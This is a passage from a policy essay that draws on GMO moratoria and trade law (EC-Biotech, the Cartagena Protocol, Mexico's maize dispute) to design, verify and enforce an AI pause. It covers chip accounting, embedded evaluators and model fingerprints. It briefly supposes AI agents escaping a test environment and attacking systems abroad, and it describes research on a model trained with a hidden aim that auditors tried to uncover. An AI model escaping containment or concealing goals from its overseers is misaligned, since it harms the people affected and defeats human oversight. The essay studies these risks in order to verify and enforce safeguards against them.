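Whether a delay is undue depends more on the reason for it than on its length. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007) explain in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a paper for the UN's trade and development body, that a government may take as long as it reasonably needs to check that a product meets its requirements. The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products. One exception was a modified potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years, because the exporters hadn't shown that the time was unjustified.

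The panel rejected two possible reasons for the moratorium. One was that the EU's old law was inadequate and that approvals should wait for the new rules on labelling and tracing. The panel replied that a product couldn't fail requirements that the EU hadn't yet adopted, and that the EU could have approved products on condition that companies labelled and traced them. This matters for designing a pause because in 1999 five governments had made adopting those rules the condition for ending the moratorium. Only the EU's own legislators could meet that condition, and applicants could do nothing to bring it about.

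The other reason was that the science was still changing and called for caution. The panel accepted that a government could be cautious while it examined an application. But science is always changing, so if that alone could justify waiting, governments could put off their duty to decide indefinitely. A government short of evidence could still reach a decision, including a provisional refusal.

The EU approved two products in 2004 and argued that the panel therefore had nothing left to rule on. The panel ruled anyway, and told the EU to bring the moratorium into line with trade rules "if, and to the extent that" it still existed.

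### The national bans and the test they failed

The nine national bans were openly declared and came with written reasons, so here the panel did apply the rules on evidence. Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires a measure to be based on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 is the exception for governments that don't yet have enough evidence for one. It sets four conditions, and a provisional measure must meet all of them:

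1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Austria's ban on MON 810 maize shows how the panel applied Article 5.1. Austria had cited several studies, including John Losey's experiment on monarch caterpillars. The panel noted that Losey had tested a different kind of Bt maize and had raised a possibility of harm in the field without estimating its likelihood. The other studies and Austria's own document explaining the ban didn't estimate the likelihood of harm either, so the panel concluded that none of them was a risk assessment. The panel read Losey's paper fairly, since the research that estimated the likelihood came later.

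The panel accepted only the EU scientific committees' documents as risk assessments. Those documents were favourable to the crops, so a ban could hardly be based on them.

The governments then turned to Article 5.7, but failed to meet its first condition, that the scientific evidence be insufficient. The EU argued that evidence can be sufficient for a scientist to write an assessment but insufficient for a legislator who wants a high level of protection. The panel disagreed. It reasoned that scientists can measure a risk without knowing how much risk a country will accept, and that the evidence must have been sufficient because the EU's committees had completed assessments.

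*European Communities*, a 2009 article by the trade lawyer Howse and the economist Horn, severely criticises the panel's reasoning. Scientists usually discover that their evidence is insufficient by attempting a risk assessment, so under this reasoning a government would lose the right to be cautious once someone had attempted one. Howse and Horn also object to how the panel treated minority scientific opinion. An earlier WTO ruling, on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, had allowed governments to act on the views of respected scientists outside the mainstream. The panel accepted such views only if they appeared within a proper risk assessment, which excludes most criticism published after the assessment it addresses.

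They are right about both points, and the WTO's Appellate Body partly agreed. In October 2008, in a later case about the same beef, it held that a government may take a provisional measure when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the older evidence still supports an objective assessment. This rule would have helped justify some of the nine bans more than others. Howse and Horn think the new studies of Bt176 maize raised real doubts about the original assessment, while the new studies of T25, a herbicide-tolerant maize, added little.

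### How the Protocol differs

The Cartagena Protocol also lets a government refuse a product when evidence is missing, but asks less of it afterwards.

| | SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | Protocol, Article 10(6) |
|---|---|---|
| When a government may act | Relevant evidence is insufficient | Missing evidence leaves the extent of possible harm uncertain |
| Basis for acting | Whatever pertinent information is available | A risk assessment, however incomplete |
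| Who must seek more evidence | The government | Nobody, so in practice the exporter |
| Review | Within a reasonable period | When the government chooses, or when an exporter brings new evidence and asks |

A country that belongs to both treaties can satisfy both, because the Protocol does not prevent it from commissioning research or setting a review date. It gets into difficulty only if it refuses a crop and then waits, as Kenya did with its open-ended import ban of 2012.

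Oliva and Zarrilli worried about the effect on poorer countries. Several African governments had based strict import laws on the Protocol's flexibility, but WTO law seemed to allow them much less.

### Why the panel left the Protocol and precaution aside

The EU asked the panel to interpret the SPS Agreement in light of the Protocol. The Vienna Convention, which sets out how to interpret treaties, requires a court to take account of other rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel had to decide which parties the convention means.

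In *European Communities* (2006), the WTO panel took the phrase to mean all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, which here meant every WTO member. The Protocol clearly failed that test because none of the three complaining countries had joined it. It had also entered into force about two weeks after the WTO set up the panel. The panel saw no reason why a country would agree to let a treaty it had rejected change the meaning of its other treaties.

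That last argument is strong where a complaining country has not joined the other treaty, but the rule is broader than the case needed. The WTO has so many members that almost no environmental treaty will ever include them all. The panel noticed this problem and left open what should happen when every country in a dispute has joined the other treaty. It also said it could use other treaties to find the ordinary meaning of a word, but didn't find it necessary or appropriate to use the Protocol this way.

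Howse and Horn complain that the panel gave no further explanation. The EU had never asked it to put the Protocol above trade law, and the two preamble recitals that negotiators had fought over in Montreal would have ruled that out anyway. It wanted help with vague terms such as "undue delay". The Protocol's 270-day deadline for decisions on seed is at least some evidence of what governments consider a normal delay. (It's doubtful that this would have saved a moratorium of four years.)

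The EU also argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law, binding even on countries outside the Protocol. The United States replied that precaution is an "approach", not a principle, because it has no single agreed wording. The panel noted that legal scholars were divided and that no international court had settled the question, and it declined to rule on it. The Appellate Body had also declined to do so in the first hormones case in 1998, where it said that Article 5.7 reflects precaution but that the principle can't excuse a measure that breaks the agreement's other rules.

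Oliva and Zarrilli find the panel's reasoning here rather weak. The panel had accepted that it would need to consider precaution if precaution were a general principle, but then said it didn't need to determine whether it was one. Its caution is understandable, though, because a ruling either way would have had consequences far beyond modified maize.

### What the exporters won

The WTO adopted the report on 21 November 2006, and the EU didn't appeal. Less than a month later the Commission asked the member states to make Austria lift its bans on two kinds of maize. Only four of the 25 supported the Commission: Britain, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Sweden.

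The EU initially had a year to comply, and the deadline was later extended to 11 January 2008. That month France, where farmers had been growing MON 810, announced a new ban on it. The United States asked for permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits from the EU. The EU objected, which sent the request to arbitration, and in February the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration. USTR still lists the case as pending. Canada extended the EU's deadline five more times before settling in July 2009, and Argentina settled in March 2010. Canada and Argentina mainly got a promise of regular talks with the EU about biotechnology.

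Import approvals resumed, which had some value for countries that export animal feed. A 2015 directive gave governments a way to prevent cultivation without arguing about safety. A government can ask the company to exclude its territory from the authorisation, and if the company doesn't object, the government doesn't have to justify the exclusion. If the company refuses, the government can impose a ban, which must be reasoned, proportionate and non-discriminatory. By October 2015, 17 countries and four regions of two others had used the directive to keep genetically modified crops out of their fields.

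The directive fits a part of the EC-Biotech report that favoured the EU. The panel held that a single ban with two purposes can count as two measures. If one purpose is health and the other is, for example, ethical, the ban may violate the SPS Agreement and still be lawful under other WTO agreements, which don't require a scientific basis. Howse and Horn generally agree, but note the odd result that a country may find it easier to ban meat that isn't kosher or halal than meat it believes to be poisonous.

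They also warn that voters who supported a ban because they feared for their health might not support it for other reasons. This has hardly been a problem in Europe, where nobody has challenged the directive at the WTO, perhaps because it affects only seed, a small trade compared with grain. When the Commission proposed a similar right to refuse modified food and feed, which would have affected far more trade, the European Parliament rejected it.

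### Mexico's maize

A more recent dispute, over Mexico's restrictions on modified maize, moved faster. In February 2023 Mexico's president immediately banned modified maize from dough and tortillas and told government agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States challenged both measures under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which has its own rules on health measures. A panel began work that August and issued its final report on 20 December 2024. The United States won all seven of its claims, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025).

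Mexico declared the measures ineffective in early February 2025. According to Opportimes, its economy ministry still believed they were consistent with protecting public health and indigenous rights, but said it would respect the ruling. The ministry explained that Mexico had won a case about cars under the same system and wanted the system to survive.

Mexico also had more to lose than the EU. It was the largest foreign customer for American maize, buying $5.6 billion worth in 2024, and it sells most of its exports to the United States. President Trump had threatened Mexico with a 25% tariff that same week and then postponed it, so it is hard to know how much of Mexico's compliance was due to the panel.

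Six weeks later Mexico changed its constitution. The decree, *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025), calls maize an element of national identity and requires its cultivation to be free of genetic modification by techniques that "overcome the natural barriers of reproduction or recombination". The wording is close to the Protocol's and leaves the same doubt about gene editing. Congress had 180 days to adapt other laws.

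For other uses of modified maize, including imported grain, the decree only requires an evaluation to keep them free of threats to biosafety, health and Mexico's "biocultural heritage". Mexico thus gave up its restriction on imported grain, which had cost American farmers money. The ban on growing modified maize, which didn't cost them money, is now in the constitution, so an ordinary law can't remove it. Mexican farmers had already been unable to grow the crop for years. The evaluation could still cause a new dispute if Mexico used it to keep out grain without a risk assessment.

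### The trade rules an AI pause would meet

The SPS Agreement probably wouldn't apply to AI. It covers risks from pests, diseases and unsafe food. The EC-Biotech panel read these categories broadly enough to treat an unwanted modified plant as a pest, but software is much harder to fit into them. A government could try to argue that a model which helps people make biological weapons spreads disease, but it would have little reason to, because the agreement would only give it more to prove.

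Which rules do apply depends on what a pause restricts.

| Restriction | Most relevant rules | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models at home | Probably none | Little, since no import is involved |
| Foreign models that run on servers abroad | Services agreement | A total ban may break a promise of market access |
| Robots and other devices with a model inside | Agreement on technical barriers to trade | The rule must not restrict trade more than necessary |
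| Sale of models whose developers refuse inspection | Source-code clauses | Exceptions may cover only specific investigations |
| Exports of AI chips | General rules on trade in goods | Export bans need an exception, usually security |

A pause on training is the easiest measure to defend under trade law, and it would also slow AI the most. Trade law is a problem mainly for countries without frontier developers, because their leverage consists of refusing access to their markets.

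The biggest difficulty for AI moratoria would be the WTO's services agreement, because customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet. Many members, including the United States and the EU, promised in the 1990s to admit foreign computer services. Nobody has established whether this covers a frontier model, but old promises can cover more than governments expected. In 2005 the WTO ruled for Antigua and Barbuda in a case about American restrictions on online gambling. The United States insisted that it had never meant its promise on recreational services to include gambling, but the Appellate Body held that the promise did include it, and that a complete ban on remote supply amounts to a quota of zero.

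The General Agreement on Trade in Services has exceptions for measures needed to protect public order, public morals or human life, but a government using them has to treat similar countries alike. The United States lost a dispute over its ban on online gambling partly because its law appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races online. A country that barred American models after the Hugging Face attack but admitted equally capable Chinese ones would have the same problem. A treaty might have it too if its members refused models from non-members, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with ozone-depleting chemicals.

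A member that has promised access and requires a licence must also tell an applicant its decision within a reasonable period after receiving a complete application. A licensing office that never answered would be in roughly the EU's position in EC-Biotech. Waiting for the government to set up a testing institute might not justify the delay any more than waiting for a labelling law did in that case.

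For devices, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade recognises safety and national security as legitimate aims. It doesn't require a risk assessment, though scientific and technical information is a relevant factor in judging the risk.

Source-code clauses in trade agreements could affect verification of a pause more than they affect the pause itself. The USMCA forbids its members to demand access to software's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of sale. A regulator may still ask for the code for a specific investigation or inspection. Auditors checking a limit on pretraining loss would need permanent access, which fits this exception less well. It's also unclear whether a model's parameters count as source code, since they come from training rather than from a programmer. Countries that want inspections would do well to secure a clear exception before they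 sign another such clause.

### Security exceptions and export controls

Governments that restrict AI often give national security as the reason, and WTO law has an exception for it. A member may take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests during war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019, when one ruled in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that it could examine whether an emergency existed.

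Fear of an accident probably isn't an emergency of this kind. A large attack by AI agents might be one, particularly if governments blamed each other for it, but a pause is supposed to start before such an attack. A separate exception covers action under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security. If the Security Council ordered a pause, its members could enforce it at the border with little fear of a trade case, but either the United States or China could veto the resolution.

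China has proposed its own export controls. AsiaOne reported that a draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to serve foreign customers through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk noted that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

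The draft restricts who may hold a copy of a model but not who may use one, and it doesn't slow development. It is better drafted, though, than the letter that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June, because companies can read which technologies are on the list and object before it becomes final. WTO law barely applies to either measure, because its rules against export restrictions cover goods, and its services agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers seeking to enter a market.

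Even where a rule applies, there may be nobody to enforce it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty body, which stops the ruling from taking effect. The United States did this after panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

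### Drafting a pause to survive a challenge

The national bans in EC-Biotech were open and had reasons, but the EU lost the dispute over them because they lacked both an estimate of how likely the harm was and a convincing account of why nobody could make one yet. The usual advice drawn from the case, that a pause should be open, reasoned and limited in time, leaves out this requirement. The EU also lost over its undeclared moratorium, which it could hardly justify while denying that it existed. Because the moratorium was undeclared, however, it escaped the rules on evidence that applied to the bans.

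Article 5.7 is a good model for an AI pause, even though it wouldn't be binding. A government following it would publish the evidence it had, say what was missing, fund research to fill the gap, and set a date to review the pause. It would state any reasons other than safety separately, so that the pause didn't depend on a single argument. It would also have to apply the same rules to foreign and domestic developers. A pause that met these conditions would be much easier to defend under the services agreement's exceptions, and probably easier to defend to voters.

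A trade ruling only partly determines whether a restriction survives. Antigua won its gambling case, and arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States never reopened its market to Antiguan websites. The EU has kept genetically modified crops out of most of its fields for two decades after losing its case, whereas Mexico withdrew its import measures within weeks of losing. A bloc the size of the EU could probably maintain a restriction on American AI models for years, lawful or not, but a small country that depends on American trade might have to drop even a well-drafted one as soon as the United States threatened a tariff.

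## Checking compliance and dealing with breaches

Even if a restriction survives a trade dispute, somebody still has to check that people obey it. Countries that import GMOs rely on shipping documents and DNA tests, but officials did not discover either of the two most expensive breaches. For AI, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic in October 2026 and are starting at OpenAI this month. Most of the other tools for checking a pause have been proposed but not put into practice.

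### Shipping documents

Under Article 18 of the Cartagena Protocol, the documents shipped with a living modified organism (LMO) depend on its intended use. Documents for seed must identify the organism and its relevant traits, and declare that the shipment complies with the Protocol. Documents for laboratory organisms must explain how to handle them safely and who will receive them. Documents for grain need only state that the cargo "may contain" LMOs and is not intended for planting, and give a contact for further information.

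The members had until September 2005 to settle the details for grain but did so six months late, in Curitiba, Brazil. An exporter who has kept crops separate and knows that a cargo includes LMOs must write that it "contains" them. Other exporters can still write "may contain". An exporter who mixes crops therefore has less to disclose than one who keeps careful records.

### How a DNA test works

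Many modified crops share a few pieces of DNA, such as a genetic switch taken from the cauliflower mosaic virus. Laboratories can screen for these cheaply, but a positive result doesn't show which crop is present or whether anyone has approved it.

For that, the laboratory needs a test specific to one modification. An inserted gene lands at a particular place in the plant's DNA, and the sequence where the insert meets the plant's own DNA is unique to that product. The laboratory copies this sequence until there is enough to measure. It then estimates the percentage of modified maize by comparing the amount of this sequence with the amount of a gene that all maize has.

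The developer knows the sequence at the join and has reference material, meaning seed or flour with a known content of the modification. Without this material, a laboratory can't confirm that the test works or calibrate the percentage. To get approval under EU law, the applicant must supply a detection method and samples, and an EU laboratory validates the method. The Protocol's list of what an exporter must send with a notification includes neither the method nor the samples. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Protocol's members acknowledged in 2022 that laboratories lacked money and accessible reference materials.

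Inspectors also have to test enough grain. If a share c of the kernels is modified, a random sample of n kernels contains no modified kernels with probability (1 − c)^n. At 0.1% contamination, a sample of 1,000 kernels has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none.

| Kernels tested | Chance of missing 0.1% | Chance of missing 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 67% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.01% |
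| 3,000 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |

Three thousand kernels weigh only about a kilogram, but inspectors have to collect them in many small portions from all over the cargo. This is because the calculation assumes that the modified kernels are evenly mixed, when maize from one farm may all be in one corner of a ship's hold.

The EU uses both percentages in the table. A product needs no label if an authorised modification makes up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient and got there accidentally or unavoidably. The 0.9% threshold was a political compromise between the 1% the Commission proposed and the 0.5% the Parliament wanted. Food may not contain any unauthorised modification. In feed, since 2011, officials have disregarded traces of up to 0.1% if the crop is awaiting EU approval or its approval has expired. This is roughly the lowest level that laboratories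 can measure consistently, so it reflects the limits of testing rather than a judgement about safety. The tolerance applies only if reference material is available, which gives developers a reason to supply it.

None of this helps much with gene editing, because many edits leave no join between inserted and original DNA. In 2020 a team with funding from Greenpeace and other groups published a test for a herbicide-tolerant canola from the American company Cibus. The test could find the one-letter change in the plant's DNA, but Cibus said the change had arisen by chance in a cell culture, and the test couldn't show otherwise. To find out how such a plant came about, an inspector has to look at the breeder's records.

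### StarLink, LL601 and Brazilian soy

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize from Aventis, for animal feed and industrial use but not for food, because its protein broke down slowly in digestion, as some allergens do. Farmers grew it on less than 0.5% of the American maize area and had to keep it out of the food supply. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled about 300 products, and Japan and South Korea bought less American maize. Aventis gave up its approval that autumn, and in 2003 farmers who hadn't grown StarLink won a $110 million settlement for their losses. Government doctors investigated 28 people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the protein was responsible.

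LL601, a herbicide-tolerant rice, was not approved for any use. Field trials ended in 2001, and the developer, which later became part of Bayer, never brought it to market. In January 2006 a foreign customer of Riceland, an Arkansas farmers' cooperative, found modified DNA in American rice. Bayer told the US government on 31 July that the DNA came from LL601, and the public heard about it on 18 August. The rice contained about 6 modified grains in 10,000. A test of 3,000 grains would miss contamination at that level about one time in six.

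Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, and the EU demanded a test certificate for each cargo. The United States approved the modified rice, LL601, that November. Its officials investigated for 14 months but did not establish how the modification had entered the seed supply. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 farmers.

Brazil's breach was widely known. Its regulator approved a glyphosate-tolerant soybean in 1998, but a consumer group and Greenpeace blocked it in court. Farmers in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul smuggled in seed from Argentina instead. By 2003 the modified plants made up most of the state's soy, and President Lula's new government had to choose between destroying the harvest and allowing its sale. In March it permitted the sale as an exception. That September it let farmers who had saved seed plant it for another season, and it made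 a similar exception in 2004. A biosafety law permanently legalized the crop in March 2005.

The LL601 rice contamination was expensive because it was discovered late. About five years passed between the last trials and the first positive test, and by then LL601 was in commercial seed. But quick discovery would have made little difference in Brazil, where the state was unwilling to act against thousands of farmers.

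Whether farmers could save seed also mattered. StarLink was a hybrid, whose seed doesn't breed true, so farmers had to buy more each year and the supply could be shut off at a few companies. Soybeans breed true, so a farmer with one bag can grow more seed from it. Aventis asked for a temporary food approval for StarLink, but the EPA's scientific advisers found too little evidence to rule out allergies, and the ban stayed.

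In both Brazil and the rice case, the government legalised a crop that had already spread. This may have been right on the merits, since neither crop has proved harmful. But it gives anyone thinking of breaking a moratorium reason to think the rule may change if they spread the product widely enough.

### What the Protocol does about breaches

The treaty has no inspectors. Members report on themselves, and many do so late or not at all. By the end of 2022, about three years after the deadline, 135 members of the Protocol (78%) had submitted complete reports for the fourth round. The Convention on Biological Diversity listed 31 countries that had sent nothing, nine of which had also skipped the round before. This is partly because money to help poorer countries write their reports wasn't available before the deadline.

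A compliance committee follows up, mostly by helping governments comply. Article 34 requires the committee's procedures to offer advice or assistance where appropriate, and keeps them separate from formal disputes between members. The members can also collectively caution a government or publish its failure to comply. In 2022 their decision on compliance consisted largely of reminders, a survey on why governments were struggling, and a request for donations to help Barbados, Kyrgyzstan, Morocco and Oman carry out their plans to comply. The Protocol's core budget for 2023 was just under $3 million.

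This approach works for a treaty whose typical offender is a small ministry that hasn't passed a law. It would work poorly for an AI pause, because the likely offender would be a rich company or a powerful state, and one forbidden training run could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

Article 25 requires each member to have measures to prevent illegal shipments and, if appropriate, punish them. A country that receives an illegal shipment may ask the country of origin to take back or destroy the LMO at its own expense. The article covers only movements between members, so nobody could have used it against American maize or rice.

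Article 17, on accidental releases, would be more useful for AI. A government that learns of a release likely to cause significant harm across a border must immediately warn the affected countries, including those outside the treaty. It should tell them what escaped, when, and what they can do about it. An AI version could require the same warning when AI agents break out of a test environment and attack systems abroad.

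The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, the liability treaty with 55 members, makes whoever controls an LMO responsible for preventing or repairing the damage it does. If they fail to act, the government can do the work and recover the cost from them. The treaty defines damage as measurable and significant harm to biodiversity, with human health taken into account. The losses from StarLink and LL601 were lost sales, which the treaty leaves to national law. American courts dealt with both, and the size of the settlements suggests that ordinary liability can be a stronger deterrent than the treaty. But liability works only up to what a company can pay, and the attack that Amodei fears could cost more than any developer has. A pause would need compulsory insurance or a common fund to cover the rest.

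### Counting chips

AI chips are the part of the industry most like cargo. They are physical, they can't reproduce, and very few factories can make the best ones.

The most detailed plan for using this is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superhuman AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Members would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. They would also track new chips from the factory, and could demand an inspection if they suspected a breach. Sixteen chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10^24, so the draft can exempt smaller clusters.

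Scher and colleagues thought their plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, but that better training methods could weaken it, so they also wanted to ban some research into those methods. Such research is much harder to check than a building full of chips. They accepted that the political will for such a treaty didn't exist.

Chip accounting has to be very accurate. If factories have sold 5 million advanced chips and governments can locate 98% of them, the missing 100,000, running at 40% of their top speed, could reach 10^26 operations in about a month. But somebody would first have to gather them in one network, and a data centre of that size needs more than 100 megawatts of power, which is difficult to hide. Inspectors can compare chip sales with electricity use and satellite images, so they may still detect a breach when one record is wrong.

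In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in a report on verifying international AI agreements, described six largely independent ways to check how people use large numbers of chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. If each method had a 50% chance of detecting a breach and they were fully independent, the chance of all six missing it would be less than 2%. In practice the methods would share some weaknesses, so that chance would be higher. Baker and colleagues also warned that many of the devices had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

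### Checking a declared training run

Inspectors who know where the chips are also need to know what they are used for. A developer could declare each large training run in advance, and inspectors could then check whether the declared runs account for the computing. A data centre with 50,000 chips, again running at 40% of top speed, performs about 5 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If its owner has declared one run of 10^25 operations, the owner has to explain the other four-fifths. That computing may have gone to serving customers, so inspectors would need usage records too.

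In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the declaration itself. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training, and the developer would keep a record of its code and data. Inspectors could pick a short stretch between two snapshots, repeat the training and see whether they got the same result. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Large clusters don't always produce exactly the same numbers twice, so inspectors need a tolerance, much as grain laboratories do.

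They would check a limit on pretraining loss or measured capabilities in a similar way, by running the test themselves on a saved copy of the model instead of accepting the company's figure. They would also have to confirm that the copy matched the model the company used.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step of Amodei's plan has advanced further than any other part of AI verification. In his September essay, Amodei said embedded evaluators should check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

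Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders need to be present so early. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The Hugging Face attack came from that stage. A breach of a pause on training would likewise happen long before there was a product to test.

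Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. The METR team's access is a large change from the terms of an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers saw only the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything.

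Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a pilot that gives Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce considerably narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

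| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Employee-like, with internal tools | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
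| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training records and pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and considers OpenAI's partners credible, but concludes that the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That is a fair assessment. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which outsiders could hardly have hoped for a year ago.

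The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious one for verifying a pause. Transluce can't publish what it finds about these models, which are the ones a pause on training would cover. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would learn of a breach, but competitors who had stopped work on the understanding that OpenAI had stopped too would not.

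The comparison with banks also makes AI evaluators seem more independent than they are. Bank supervisors work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records. An AI company picks its evaluators and decides what they may see and, as with METR's November report on Anthropic, how much they may publish. The Chinese government is unlikely to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, so a treaty between the two countries would need inspectors whom both accept.

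The White House accord is moving slowly in the same direction. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Their minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until 31 January, so the companies may hire auditors before they have many standards to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

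Evaluators would be more useful in verifying a pause if they had a precise claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. A claim such as "We have started no training run above this size since November" would be unusually easy for evaluators inside the company to check. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next large run until January offers a chance to try this with little at stake.

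### What could serve as reference material

A grain laboratory compares an unknown sample with one whose contents it knows. For an AI model that a company has declared, the model's own file can serve as the known sample. The company calculates a short code, or fingerprint, from the file and deposits the code with the regulator, so it never has to hand over the file itself. Inspectors later calculate the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers, and if the two match, it is the same model that was assessed. But any further training changes the fingerprint completely, without showing whether the change to the model was trivial or important, so companies would have to register every update.

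Inspectors also need to know how good their methods are, which they can test on a model with a known fault. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. One experiment with four teams is thin evidence, but it supports evaluators who ask for more than chat access. A regulator could require inspectors to pass such a test before relying on them, and to retake it as models improve.

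Inspectors have nothing to compare an undeclared model with. Laboratories outside the United States had the same problem with LL601 until Bayer supplied a test and control samples, because a developer has no reason to provide these if it hasn't sought approval. An AI regulator would have to find a secret training run through chip records, electricity use or a report from an employee.

### Once a model's file is public

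Article 25's remedy of returning or destroying the goods would be meaningless for a published model, because nobody can recall it. The model would be much more like Brazil's soybeans than StarLink, because there would be no supplier left to cut off.

Governments could still use chip accounting and rules for cloud companies to limit what most people could do with a very large model, because running it for many users or training it much further takes a lot of chips. Neither measure would stop a small group from using the copy it had. Victims could sue the developer, but they would have to show which model was used in the attack, and a fingerprint on a regulator's list doesn't help if nobody can examine the attacker's computer.

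Enforcement therefore has to happen after training starts but before the model is published, while the file is still on one company's servers. Deleting it then would cost the company its investment but wouldn't ruin thousands of farmers, so a government would find it easier to be firm than Lula did. It would help if the treaty set the penalty beforehand. It could require supervised deletion or sealed storage of any model trained in breach of a pause, and bar the developer from selling it even after the pause ended. Without such a rule, the company would argue that the model already existed, that rivals would soon have one as good, and that destroying it would be a waste.

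## What the pauses cost and what they prevented

The cost of a pause on modified crops is easier to measure than the harm it prevented. A field trial can show what farmers would have earned from a banned seed, but nobody can observe the harm that a ban avoided.

### The brinjal trial in Bangladesh

Bangladesh approved insect-resistant brinjal in 2013, three years after India put its own version on hold. The crop's main pest is a borer that tunnels into the fruit and shoots, and farmers spray against it 23 to 140 times a season.

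Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021) report a randomised trial of the new seed in *The Impacts of GM Foods*. A survey firm picked 100 villages at random to grow modified brinjal and another 100 to grow an ordinary variety, with six farms in each village. Both groups got seedlings, fertiliser and much the same training, and each farmer planted about 0.04 hectares. Modified brinjal raised yields by 3,564 kg per hectare (51%) and cut pesticide spending by $85 per hectare (37.5%).

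The percentages probably overstate the crop's benefits a little. They seem to come from a statistical model that uses logarithms. An earlier version, *Economic and Health Impacts of Genetically Modified Eggplant* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2019), reports simple averages of about a third for both effects, which is still large. At the end of the season, the borer had infested 1.8% of the modified plants and 33.9% of the ordinary ones. People in households with the modified crop were 6.2 percentage points less likely to report symptoms that pesticides can cause, such as headaches or eye irritation.

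IFPRI, the research institute that ran the trial, estimates the extra profit at $400 per hectare, or about $16 on a plot of the size in the trial. The trial covered one winter season in four districts chosen for their good markets. Farmers knew which seed they had and reported their own harvests and health. One season can't show whether the borer will evolve resistance. Indian farmers grow other varieties and sell at other prices, so the results give only a rough idea of what they lost.

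### Golden Rice

The most disputed cost estimates concern Golden Rice, a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of going blind.

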